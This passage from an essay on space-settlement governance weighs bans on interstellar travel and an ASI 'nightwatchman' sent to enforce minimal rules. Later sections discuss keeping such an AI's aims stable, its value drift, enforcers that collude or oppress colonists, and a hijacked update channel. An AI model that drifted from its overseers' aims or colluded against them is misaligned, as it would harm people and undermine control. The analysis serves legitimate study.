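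A larger settlement might soon make its own air, water, food and fuel but still import medicines, machine parts and computer chips. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* suggests that control at this stage would depend on permission to dock, insurance and electronic access keys. An embargo might mean letting the keys expire rather than sending patrols. Courts could also seize property that a settlement's owners kept on Earth. A reader of Ground Based Space Matters points out that money spent on space goes to firms and workers on the ground, where courts have jurisdiction.

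Cutting off physical supplies would work slowly, even against a colony that could not survive without them. If ships reach Mars only every 26 months, the colonists must always store enough to last until the next one, and a prudent colony would store enough to survive a failed delivery. An embargo would then take between 26 and 52 months to exhaust the colony's stores. It would also put everyone there at risk of death, including the children, whereas the presenters on Radio Caroline could always go ashore. An authority might be unwilling to carry the embargo through, and the colonists might guess this.

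Eventually a settlement might make everything itself, including chips, and most of its people might have been born there. The authority would then have to rely on persuasion, trade or force. Before AGI, a settlement would probably have needed a very large population to become completely independent, and Musk has spoken of a million people on Mars. With capable AI and robots, the 5,000 might become independent much sooner.

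Some writers would place a settlement under outside rule at first and let it govern itself later. Salmeri thinks that authorities on Earth may legitimately govern a settlement while it depends on Earth, and that it should become independent once it has a separation of powers and can protect basic rights. Gangale, in *The Martian Federalist Series 3*, proposes a temporary trusteeship modelled on the United Nations system that prepared territories for self-government.

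These proposals make sense for taxes, schools and most other laws. But a ban on weapons that could kill millions should not lapse just when a colony becomes able to build them without outside help. For that ban to last, the authority has to set up a way to enforce it before the colonists stop needing things from Earth.

### Whoever controls the air

Colonists who no longer depend on Earth may still depend on whoever runs their life support. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued since 2009 that this dependence makes tyranny especially likely in space. On Mars, unlike on Earth, someone has to produce the air, and a ruler who controlled the machines could threaten to cut it off for anyone who disobeyed. A dissident could not easily leave, because she would die outside without a suit and might have to wait two years for the next ship.

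The environment would also give well-meaning leaders reasons to restrict people. One careless or angry resident could damage a wall and kill everyone behind it, so a colony would probably monitor its rooms and limit who could touch its equipment. The 5,000 left home because AI ran too much of daily life, but on Mars they might need automated systems to monitor their air constantly. Under these conditions, they would have less freedom than before they exercised their exit right.

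Salter is more optimistic about private settlements. He praises a model lease that the anthropologist Spencer MacCallum published in 1996 for an imaginary orbital community. The company that owns the community rents sites to its members and promises not to tax them. If the company governs badly, members can leave and its property loses value. Salter accepts that the option to leave matters less early on, when there are few other communities. On Mars that period could last for decades, and a landlord who also controlled the air and the ships would have little to fear from unhappy tenants.

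Zubrin has argued that tyrannical colonies would fail because nobody would move to them. The planetary scientist Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that most people who migrated to the United States were moving to a country that already had a constitution and a stable government. He also reports Cockell's response that a totalitarian state might found a colony itself. Even if Zubrin is right about the first settlers, their children will not have chosen to live there, and a free colony could become a tyranny after they are born.

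Control of the air probably gives a ruler less than absolute power. He could not suffocate one family unless he could seal off their home, and the technicians who run the machines might refuse. Having several air plants under separate control would weaken the threat further. People on a submarine also depend completely on whoever runs its life support, but its captain answers to a court on land. Cockell's argument therefore gives colonists a good reason to want some outside protection, even if they went to Mars to escape outside authority.

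It is also a reason to limit what that outside authority can do. A remote switch for the colony's air would let the authority respond to a breach within 45 minutes, but it would also give the authority the same power that makes a local tyrant dangerous.

### Whether settlement would lead to war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case against settling space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He supports satellites that monitor arms treaties and watch for asteroids, but he opposes colonies, mining and very large structures in space because he doubts that people will create institutions strong enough to control them.

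Deudney (2016) argues in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* that settled worlds with no common government would come to fear each other, as independent powers on Earth have done. They would also have far more destructive power, since the technology needed to spread through the solar system could do more damage than nuclear weapons. To protect itself, Earth would unite under a strongly hierarchical government and surround itself with weapons. If he is right, people who stayed on Earth would lose much of their freedom because others left.

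Deudney adds that whoever controlled the space around Earth could dominate everyone below. He thinks any very large structure in orbit would have military uses, even if its builders had peaceful intentions. Over a longer period, colonists might alter themselves biologically until they had little in common with people on Earth. He compares making spaceflight cheaper to making uranium enrichment cheaper. He later told Crawford that he wanted to postpone settlement for at least several centuries, not rule it out forever.

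Deudney fears that somebody will use an asteroid as a weapon. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across, arriving at 20 kilometres per second, would release about 60,000 megatons of energy, more than a thousand times as much as the largest bomb ever tested. Changing its speed by two centimetres per second would move it by roughly the Earth's radius over ten years, which could turn a near miss into a hit. But because such an attack would be slow, astronomers might notice the new orbit years before impact, in time to push the asteroid away again. The response-time condition is therefore easier to meet for an asteroid than for a virus or an ASI.

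Crawford agrees that settlement without any common government would be dangerous, but he thinks people already face this problem on Earth and will have to solve it whether or not anyone leaves. He proposes a federation that handles only what its members cannot manage separately, perhaps developed from a stronger United Nations and a world space agency. Colonies would join when they were founded, so Earth would have no reason to arm against them, and the federation would protect colonists from local tyrants. His main example is the United States, which has added 37 states to the original 13 without any of them becoming totalitarian, although he acknowledges that its democratic institutions have recently been under strain.

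Crawford argues that the solar system is not too large to govern, using Deudney's idea of "effective distance", the time a message takes to arrive. By his figures, a message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

This comparison works for making laws but not for enforcing them. In 1787 soldiers could travel almost as fast as the news that they were needed, since both went by road or by sea. News from Mars would arrive in minutes, but federal officers would need months to get there. Local police and courts could enforce most federal laws without them, as they do in existing federations. The delay would become a problem if the local police were protecting lawbreakers.

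A federation would also have to decide whether its members may leave. The United States settled that question with a civil war, which Crawford treats as the one significant exception to peace among the states. Gangale's proposed Martian constitution includes an easy right of secession. A compromise would let a settlement leave the government of Mars but not the federation, so it could change nearly all its laws but would still be bound by the minimum rules.

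## Colonies around other stars, and proposals to ban or delay them

If the 5,000 moved to a planet ten light years away, an authority on Earth would need about thirty years to respond to a breach, even with ships travelling at half the speed of light. Some writers expect a government that cares about its rules to be tempted to stop such departures altogether, and others think it should stop them.

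### Why a world government might forbid departure

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that human organisations have kept growing in size and scope, and expects much stronger global government over the coming centuries. He thinks many people would welcome it because they dislike what unmanaged competition produces, such as overpopulation, harsh economic rivalry, and values that drift until their descendants care about quite different things. Artificial life would speed up all of these.

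Independent colonies could undo a government's work on such problems. They might let their populations explode, adopt values that people at home find repugnant, or outcompete home industries. Governing them from Earth would be very hard, since colonists would wait years for approval of every decision and could not take part as equals without slowing everyone down. Control would also have to succeed every time, because a single colony that escaped for good and kept expanding could cancel the successes elsewhere. Such an escape becomes more likely as colonies multiply, spread out and gain better technology. A government that valued its regulations might therefore ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

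Hanson forecasts this ban but does not recommend it. He also suggests that alien civilisations may have adopted one, but this is much more speculative, and his forecast does not depend on it.

The damage from one failure depends on what the government wants to protect. If one planet in a thousand permitted slavery, its slaves would suffer terribly, but people on the other 999 would still be free. The argument is much stronger if the rebels spread. A colony that expanded twice as fast as its law-abiding neighbours could eventually surround them and settle nearly all the space beyond, leaving most people under its rules.

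Hanson's forecast requires a world government able to impose a ban, and Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, gives reasons to doubt that one will form. He draws three working hypotheses from the history of agreements about the seabed, Antarctica and the Moon: that some or all of the major spacefaring states will oppose any new organisation with authority over their activities in space, that some will refuse to be compelled to share resources, and that new space treaties will attract too few of these states to matter. The Moon Agreement of 1979 has seventeen parties, and by his account none of them can launch its own spacecraft.

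The Outer Space Treaty applies between the stars as it does on Mars, but it relies on visits for inspection, which Haqq-Misra thinks may be infeasible at such distances. He also writes that, under any treaty, an interstellar crew must produce everything it needs, keep births and deaths in balance so that it does not outgrow its life support, and probably make many decisions without waiting for Earth. An authority could not enforce rules on such a self-sufficient crew by cutting off its supplies.

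Haqq-Misra accepts that his political hypotheses could be wrong. Governments might also cooperate far better than today's if they had given trusted AIs the final say over weapons, as in *AI 2040*. Otherwise, states will probably find it as hard to agree on a ban as on a common government for the colonies.

### Dangers that could cross a galaxy

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, wants a ban on safety grounds. He argues that some disasters might spread through the whole galaxy from a single source, and that each new colony is one more place where somebody could start one. He agrees that settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, nuclear war and other disasters that ruin one world at a time, and that settling distant stars would protect it against stellar explosions.

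Some of Stone's examples would require extreme engineering. Self-replicating machines could land on a planet, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies on to other stars, and a malicious builder could program them to destroy every civilisation they found. Other examples rely on physics that may be wrong. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a sufficiently violent event could tip a small region into a more stable one. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact.

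Stone guessed how likely each danger is to be possible, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if it happened:

| Danger | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | What the danger depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | Very advanced engineering |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Very advanced engineering |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Whether aliens exist |
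| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% | Social conjecture |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | Speculative physics |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Changes to the constants of nature | 10% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% | Speculative physics |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | Speculative physics |

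If the rows are independent, these figures imply a chance of more than 99 percent that at least one danger is both possible and capable of ending a galactic civilisation. Without the first three rows, the chance falls to 74 percent, and without vacuum decay as well, it falls to 48 percent. Most of the remaining figures are placeholders. According to a footnote in the LessWrong version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone gave speculative physics a standard 10 percent. He also assumes that his list contains fewer than half of the real dangers, because an ancient Roman could not have listed the ways AI might go wrong. That is a fair reason for humility, but his estimate of unknown dangers cannot be checked.

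Readers disputed individual rows. One pointed out that most modern theories of time travel allow only consistent histories, so nobody could use it to erase a civilisation. Another objected that the 50 percent figure for vacuum decay describes whether it can happen at all, not whether anyone could cause it. Physicists can describe a black hole heavier than everything in the observable universe, but nobody could build one. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology should be able to cause anything that physics permits. The objection seems stronger than this reply, because a process can obey every law of physics and still require more energy than anyone could gather in one place. Cosmic rays have also collided for billions of years at far higher energies than any accelerator has reached, without apparent harm.

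The night sky offers some indirect evidence about whether galaxy-ending weapons are possible. A commenter on Stone's post noted that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, so if intelligent life were common and such weapons were easy to make, somebody should have used one by now. Stone answered that nobody would be alive to notice if they had. But destruction that spreads no faster than light would leave many regions untouched for a long time, and humanity could be living in one of them. Earth's survival therefore shows only that such weapons have not yet been used close enough to destroy it, not that they are impossible.

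Stone is less certain than his title suggests. He told readers that by "probably" he meant just over 50 percent. In February 2026 he wrote that he puts the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 percent, depending on the day.

### How fast colonies would have to become safer

Stone argues that if such dangers are possible, even a tiny chance per star system adds up to near certainty over enough systems and enough time. As with enclaves on Earth, this need not follow if the hazard keeps falling, but in an expanding civilisation it would have to fall very quickly.

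Suppose that settlers spread out from Earth in every direction at a steady speed. The settled region is then a growing sphere, and the number of colonies after *t* years is proportional to *t*³. If each colony's hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*^*m*, the combined hazard of all colonies is

*H*(*t*) = constant × *t*³ ÷ *t*^*m* = constant × *t*^(3 − *m*)

The sum of *H*(*t*) over all future years is finite only if *H*(*t*) falls faster than 1/*t*. That requires 3 − *m* to be less than −1, so *m* must be greater than 4, which means each colony's hazard rate must fall faster than 1/*t*⁴. Each time the civilisation's age doubles, it has eight times as many colonies, and the next doubling takes twice as many years. The hazard rate per colony must therefore fall to less than a sixteenth of its previous value with each doubling.

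For example, suppose that in year 1,000 there are 10,000 colonies, each with a hazard rate of one in 100 million per year. The chance of at least one catastrophe after that date is as follows:

| Each colony's hazard rate when the elapsed time doubles | By year 10,000 | By year 1 million | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Falls to 1/8 | 59% | Almost 100% | 100% |
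| Falls to 1/16 | 21% | 50% | 100% |
| Falls to 1/32 | 9% | 10% | 10% |

In real space, the fourth-power condition would not apply forever. The disc of the Milky Way is only about a thousand light years thick, so once the settled region is wider than that, the number of colonies grows roughly with the square of time. When the galaxy is full, the number stops growing unless people leave for other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe limits how many of those they can ever reach. But a full galaxy might contain 100 billion colonies, and to keep their combined hazard at one in a million per year, each would need a hazard rate of one in 100 million billion per year.

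It also matters whether new colonies start out safe. Suppose instead that each one goes through a dangerous early period, with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a galactic catastrophe before it becomes safe. After a million foundings, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 percent, however safe the older colonies had become. Settlers would have to bring safeguards with them, because a civilisation could not rely on its colonies to learn from their own mistakes.

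Two commenters on Stone's post asked whether he treats the colonies' risks as more independent than they are. If physics rules out vacuum decay, no number of colonies can cause it, so on Stone's own figure the risk from it can never exceed 50 percent. Colonies might also all be safe if they were similar enough, for instance if the same well-tested AI governed them all. The commenter who suggested this worried that such similarity would leave less room for different ways of living, which is much of the reason for letting people leave.

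Stone's own solution is demanding. The governance system he describes would have to

- spread at least as fast as the settlers,
- be impossible to overthrow or avoid,
- know every route to a galactic catastrophe or to astronomical suffering,
- observe everything relevant to those routes,
- have the power to stop anyone who took one, and
- find new alien civilisations and work with them or absorb them.

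He says that three of these requirements roughly describe God, and concludes that interstellar travel should be banned until someone solves the problem.

In 2026 Stone looked for something easier. He reasoned that colonies are dangerous because they are powerful, numerous and free to develop different aims, so changing any one of these might be enough. An enforcer could limit how much energy each colony controls, but it would need more power than anyone else. Every colony could run the same AI, though identical AIs might share a flaw. Or people could live in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside, but they would depend entirely on whoever maintained the machines. Stone chose none of these options, partly because he did not want to commit anyone to a plan so early.

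### Whether defenders would have the advantage

Self-replicating machines and hostile ASIs could destroy a galactic civilisation only if they could overcome people who had time to prepare. Stone thinks they eventually could, because at the limits of technology, destruction will be easier than protection. He imagines a probe that studies each defence it meets and redesigns itself to get through. He says in a footnote to the LessWrong version that most people he has discussed this with disagree.

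Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage. Invaders would have to bring their forces across light years, while defenders could use the resources of a whole planetary system and concentrate their forces where needed. Raiders would have little to gain, since billions of undefended stars offer the same materials and desperate defenders could destroy whatever the raiders wanted. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs could do so by radio with fewer resources.

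Ćirković also calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and as much energy as more than 3,000 suns would release if their entire mass were converted into energy. This is a good reason to dismiss that weapon, but killing the inhabitants and leaving the stars in place would take far less energy.

Another argument for defence is that distant targets can move. An attacker ten light years away sees where a space habitat was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes ten more years to arrive. If the habitat changes its velocity by one metre per second in a direction the attacker cannot predict, over those twenty years it will drift about 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. A planet can't dodge like this, so its inhabitants would have to block or survive the attack. *Space settlement and the time of perils* cites Deudney's observation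 that beam weapons lose their near-instant effect beyond the inner solar system, but notes that the delay might not matter if the energy still arrived.

The ships that carry settlers could also serve as weapons. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at half the speed of light has kinetic energy equivalent to about three million megatons of TNT, more than fifty times that of the one-kilometre asteroid in the earlier example. If it came from ten light years away, astronomers could see the launch ten years before impact, but at 99 percent of the speed of light they would have about five weeks' warning. The defenders' advantage therefore shrinks as ships get faster, even if nobody invents a new kind of weapon.

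No defence is known against vacuum decay, which would arrive without warning, but distance might save some people. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, very distant galaxies will eventually move beyond the reach of anything sent from here, even at the speed of light. One reader hoped that fast ships leaving in opposite directions could outrun disaster this way. Another pointed out that two ships each leaving Earth at 70 percent of the speed of light would separate at only 94 percent of it relative to each other, so their speed alone would never put them out of each other's reach. The expansion of space eventually would, but only after about 20 billion years by the second reader's figure. Expansion would never separate colonies within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy together.

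### Torres's case for delay, and the repression it might justify

The philosopher Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that space settlement would probably lead to war even if nobody wanted to destroy anything. In a summary for the magazine Nautilus, Torres agrees with Deudney that settlers would alter themselves, grow apart and come to fear each other, and adds that some might doubt that others were conscious. Each society would see its neighbours' defences as a threat, and might eventually decide that striking first was safer.

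On Earth, governments interrupt this spiral by punishing people who attack others. Torres thinks no government could do so between stars, because its forces would arrive decades too late. Deterrence would also work poorly. With so many civilisations nearby, the victims might not know whom to punish, and a new weapon would only need to outpace their defences briefly. Torres concludes that the longer humanity postpones settlement, the better.

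In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the legal scholar John Danaher reconstructs the argument and draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same distances. He argues that people fight over things both sides can reach. Colonies 200 light years apart would share no resources and rarely communicate, so they would have little reason to care what the others did. He adds that people who treat every conceivable threat as urgent are the most likely to strike first. Danaher's argument is convincing for colonies that mostly want to be left alone, but less convincing for the rare group that wants to kill strangers, the group that worries Stone.

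Ćirković objects that Torres's reasoning would also justify repression on Earth. If diversity leads to war, and war is bad enough to justify keeping people out of space, then governments should suppress diversity on Earth too. People on Earth may soon be able to alter their minds and bodies as radically as space colonists might, and they live within easy reach of their enemies. He finds this conclusion repugnant. In his view, history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity, and people have their freedoms by right, not as gifts from an authority.

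This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks differences are dangerous in themselves, but it is weaker against Hanson's and Stone's arguments, which depend on distance. An authority can let people on Earth live in very different ways because it could still respond if one group started building a weapon. It could not respond in time to a group around another star, however similar the settlers were. Someone could therefore consistently support a ban on interstellar travel and oppose repression on Earth. But Ćirković's warning still applies to whoever enforces the ban, since stopping every departure might require close surveillance of everyone who could build a starship.

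### A ban that must never fail

One failure may be enough to defeat a permanent ban, a weakness it shares with the colonies it is meant to prevent. If the chance of failure is one in 10,000 each year, the ban has a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 50,000. One of Hanson's readers asked what sort of tyranny could reduce escapes to zero forever, given that people escape even from North Korea.

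Enforcing a ban would be easier than policing a galaxy. Everyone would live in one solar system, where messages arrive within hours, and the number of places to watch would not grow with the cube of time. A large starship would also be hard to hide, because accelerating 1,000 tonnes to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as humanity now uses in nearly nine months. But a one-kilogram probe needs only what a large power station produces in about five days. If AI and tiny machines could build a colony from such a probe, inspectors might have to watch every powerful laser and launcher in the solar system.

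A ban would also change who leaves. If the authority allowed departures, the 5,000 could go openly, after an inspection and on agreed conditions. Under a ban, anyone who left would be breaking the law and would probably go without safeguards. Such people are more likely than ordinary settlers to want to escape all oversight. A ban that failed once in a thousand years might therefore produce fewer but more dangerous colonies.

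People who stayed home would lose some protection too. A natural disaster or a war could still kill everyone in the solar system, and the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. A government able to stop every departure might become a permanent tyranny, with nobody living beyond its reach. Whether these dangers outweigh the danger from colonies depends on how likely a galactic catastrophe is, which nobody knows.

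Many people would oppose a ban because they want humanity to spread. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks settlement is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, but recommends letting others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. This is a practical position for a minority that could not block settlement, and settlers might accept safeguards more readily than a prohibition.

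### Waiting for a long reflection

A delay restricts would-be settlers less than a permanent ban. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, having made itself reasonably safe, works out what is worth doing before committing the universe's resources to anything. Ord suggests that this might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Hanson (2021) disagrees strongly in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

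*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his criticism at length. He first observes that practically irreversible change is common. Many small choices about work, family or technology add up within decades to something that would be impractical to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also grow used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, and the reflection would itself become the kind of premature lock-in it was meant to prevent.

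In the same discussion, a defender replied that people could keep making changes that are expensive but possible to reverse, and rule out only those that nobody could ever reverse. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that if people are willing to pay enough, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. His criticism is persuasive against freezing society as a whole, but less so against postponing only interstellar departures, since people could continue to change their laws, technology and customs in the meantime.

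Even a narrow delay would need a way to end. The authority could make the restriction expire every fifty years unless a large majority renewed it, so a minority could end it by blocking renewal. However, expiry dates do not always end restrictions. Japan, for example, has repeatedly renewed its surveillance of Aum's successor groups. More time also does not guarantee better decisions. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are not safe overseers of powerful AI and that more time to think would not fix this by itself.

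Waiting would do very little harm to the future as a whole. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the part of the universe people could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A delay of 10,000 years would therefore lose about 0.0002 percent of it, a small loss compared with the benefit of even a slight reduction in the chance of a galactic catastrophe. The 5,000 would see the delay differently, because they would all die long before the authority let anyone go.

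The delay would also fail if any capable group refused to wait. Governments might fear that a rival would claim the nearest stars, and Haqq-Misra's history of space treaties suggests that some of them would decline to join. Fortunately, one early departure might not ruin the plan. Stone points out that the first interstellar ships will probably be slow, so later and faster ships could overtake them. If the distance is *d*, the later ship can wait for up to

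*d* ÷ (speed of the early ship) − *d* ÷ (speed of the later ship)

and still arrive first. For a star ten light years away and a later ship travelling at half the speed of light, this gives 980 years if the early ship travels at 1 percent of the speed of light, and 80 years if it travels at 10 percent. But if the early ship is already travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light, a pursuer at 99 percent has only about a year in which to leave.

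A strict delay therefore matters much more for fast ships than for slow ones. If the 5,000 left next century in a ship that needed a thousand years to arrive, the authority would have centuries to decide what rules should apply at their destination and to send someone ahead to enforce them. One of Stone's readers thought the order of events would favour this, because superintelligence will almost certainly exist long before an interstellar civilisation. Recent progress in AI makes that order seem likely.

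Stone is uneasy about the idea, and the travellers would have reason to be too. Their descendants could arrive after a thousand years in space and find that the authority their ancestors left had reached the planet first. If the authority plans to do this, it should tell the 5,000 travellers before they board.

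## Sending an enforcer with the colonists

To enforce its rules on a planet ten light years away, the authority needs someone there who will still follow its orders decades later. Human guards probably wouldn't, because they would marry colonists, raise children and become colonists themselves within a generation or two. A message to the planet would take ten years. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia.

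Some recent proposals would therefore let people leave any government, provided they take with them a nightwatchman, an ASI that enforces only the minimum rules. The name comes from "night-watchman state", the usual term for Nozick's minimal state. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* describes the idea in one sentence, and Forethought expanded it into a general plan in August 2026.

### What the nightwatchman would do

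Under Forethought's code, colonists must respect property rights and must not destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. The property rule would help prevent a race in which settlers waste much of a star's energy to reach unclaimed galaxies first, though Forethought is unsure how much such a race would waste.

Under this plan, humanity might delay departures until it had agreed on the code and the design, and perhaps until it had invented nearly everything it ever would and so knew which dangers to guard against. Very slow probes, and probes without self-replicating machines, could go without a nightwatchman, because Forethought thinks they pose no threat. But the first ship that could win a race for territory or cause a galactic catastrophe must carry one, because colonists might outrun or overpower an enforcer that arrived later. Nobody knows yet how advanced a ship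 would have to be to do either.

After landing, the nightwatchman has to remain strong enough to win any conflict with the colony. If it arrives with a thousand times the colony's industrial capacity, and the colony's capacity doubles every year, the colony catches up in ten years unless the nightwatchman also grows or limits the colony's growth. Forethought proposes that the nightwatchman monitor industrial build-up and the creation of new ASIs, and make sure that each new ASI either shares the nightwatchman's aims or cannot interfere with it. The nightwatchman would probably also audit how colonists use their computers and other resources.

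No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Rules made in one solar system could then spread to billions of others without a central fleet to enforce them.

Forethought also suggests some optional duties for the nightwatchmen. In its example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to run computations that the other values. If Andy cheated, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in each place could enforce the contract. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone. These services could be valuable, but they would give the nightwatchmen more reasons to examine what colonists do.

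The plan requires enforcers that almost never fail. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. It imagines billions of galaxies with millions of settled star systems each, which makes at least a million billion systems in total. To keep expected failures to 0.1, each system's nightwatchman could have at most a one in ten million billion chance of ever failing.

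Eventually the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off. Forethought suggests they do this after people have settled every star they can reach, and ideally after the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to the others, but it could still destroy every colony in its own, and nothing would remain to prevent extreme suffering. Forethought accepts this because most of the people who ever live may live after the galaxies have separated, so only a small fraction would live under surveillance.

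### Why anyone thinks it could last

No human institution has lasted even ten thousand years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen aim for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper describes this possibility without recommending it. One of its examples is a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is close to what a nightwatchman would enforce.

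In their account, past governments lost control because foreign powers intervened, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or their own people rebelled. An institution run by AI would not be threatened by ageing leaders or disloyal soldiers. Rebels and new technologies would also be much less likely to bring it down if it had overwhelming military power and no outside rivals.

The enforcing institution would still need a way to preserve its original purpose. Written rules capture only part of what their writers meant, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing entire minds instead, either AIs that have studied the institution's aims in detail or digital copies of human brains. The institution could then start up one of these minds and ask it when a new question arose.

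Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a particular point, and errors are independent, then

chance that most of three copies are wrong = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

With five copies the chance falls to about 0.001 percent, and with seven to about 0.00003 percent. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Keeping the copies in different places also protects against accidents that destroy everything in one building.

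Even with perfect storage and error-free hardware, an AI might come to want something different as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution regularly reset its AIs to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more, and test all of them in simulated emergencies. A nightwatchman that was unsure about a new kind of factory could wake several copies of its original self, describe the factory to each in a different way, and see whether they reached the same verdict.

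Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storage and military dominance are solid, but they are less certain that AIs would keep their aims, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve it by giving up all progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible. The paper cites a prediction that galaxies will not become isolated from each other for about 150 billion years, so the nightwatchmen might need to last a good part of that trillion years.

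All of this assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which means building AI that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough. Human-level AI could run the institution, and it wouldn't need to be fast or cheap because the institution would ban any competitors.

Those concessions help less when the enforcer is going to another star. If the colonists have ASI, a human-level nightwatchman could not reliably supervise it, so either the nightwatchman must be an ASI too or the colony must accept a limit on its own AI. An institution on Earth can also start out stable enough to last a few decades and improve its methods later, while a nightwatchman has to be nearly right when it leaves. Finnveden and colleagues would prefer a central source to interpret complex aims for all the other AIs,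 as far as the speed of light permits. This is hardly possible between stars, so each nightwatchman would have to interpret the code for itself.

Later discussion has not removed these doubts. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post that proposes a similar enforcer for Earth, assumes that people have solved alignment. One reader pointed to evidence that training an AI to behave in one narrow way can change its values much more broadly. An ASI trained to keep the peace would then probably acquire other aims and could not be neutral about everything else. Another reader doubted that anyone could control a truly intelligent system for long. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely limited task, but it does not explain how to prove this about an ASI.

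Some protections against drift could also restrict the colonists' freedom. If certain arguments tended to change an AI's values, a cautious institution could stop its AIs from hearing them, and might even stop other people from developing them. Finnveden and colleagues think this is unlikely to be necessary. If it were, the colonists would need the nightwatchman's permission to study philosophy, and the rules would no longer be minimal.

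### Identical or varied enforcers

If every colony had the same nightwatchman, a single flaw could endanger them all. Different designs would prevent this, but each additional design might have its own flaw. Forethought acknowledges this trade-off but doesn't say how to resolve it.

Suppose there are 1,000 colonies, each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and the designs are shared out equally:

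| Number of designs | Chance that at least one colony has a flawed enforcer | Chance that every colony does | Average number of colonies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 10 | 9.6% | Practically zero | 10 |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | Practically zero | 10 |

The average number of affected colonies is always ten, so the best choice depends on what the flaw does. If it lets colonists build a weapon that could destroy the galaxy, one flawed enforcer is enough for disaster, so a single design is safest. If it makes the enforcer attack or oppress its own colony, varied designs are much better, because a flaw in a single design would leave no free colony. The designers would have to choose before they knew which kind of flaw they had missed.

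It might be more promising to put enforcers of the same three designs in every colony and let any two overrule the third. If the designs' flaws were independent, the chance that two or more were flawed would be only 0.03 percent, and that figure would cover all 1,000 colonies together. But designers who learned from the same textbooks and checked their work with the same AI systems would probably make some of the same mistakes. If half of each design's 1 percent risk came from a flaw that all three shared, the chance of failure would be about 0.5 percent, or half the risk of using a single design. The three enforcers might also form an alliance against the colonists.

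### Updates from a distant authority

Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to change the nightwatchmen's instructions, in case people everywhere vote to forbid something new or a physicist discovers another way to destroy the universe.

This could work reasonably well for the colony of the 5,000. Their ship needs twenty years to reach its destination at half the speed of light, and a radio message needs ten, so anything the authority sends in the first ten years of the voyage will arrive by the time they land. Across a galaxy, the delays are much longer. A voter 50,000 light years from where the votes are counted would learn the result 100,000 years after voting. If a physicist on Earth discovered a new weapon and a colonist 40,000 light years away discovered it a thousand years later, the warning from Earth would not reach the colony's nightwatchman for another 39,000 years.

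Forethought replies that people will probably have finished the relevant science before they leave, so such warnings should be unnecessary. That may be true, but the plan then depends on a long delay and on nobody overlooking anything. An intelligent nightwatchman could also recognise a new weapon for itself if its instructions forbade destroying the galaxy by any means, rather than listing particular machines, but it would then need more discretion to decide what counted as a danger.

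Whoever controls the updates controls every colony they can reach. Suppose a small group seizes power on Earth and sends out a new rule requiring obedience to its leader. The message would carry the correct digital signature, and a nightwatchman ten light years away could not independently find out what had happened.

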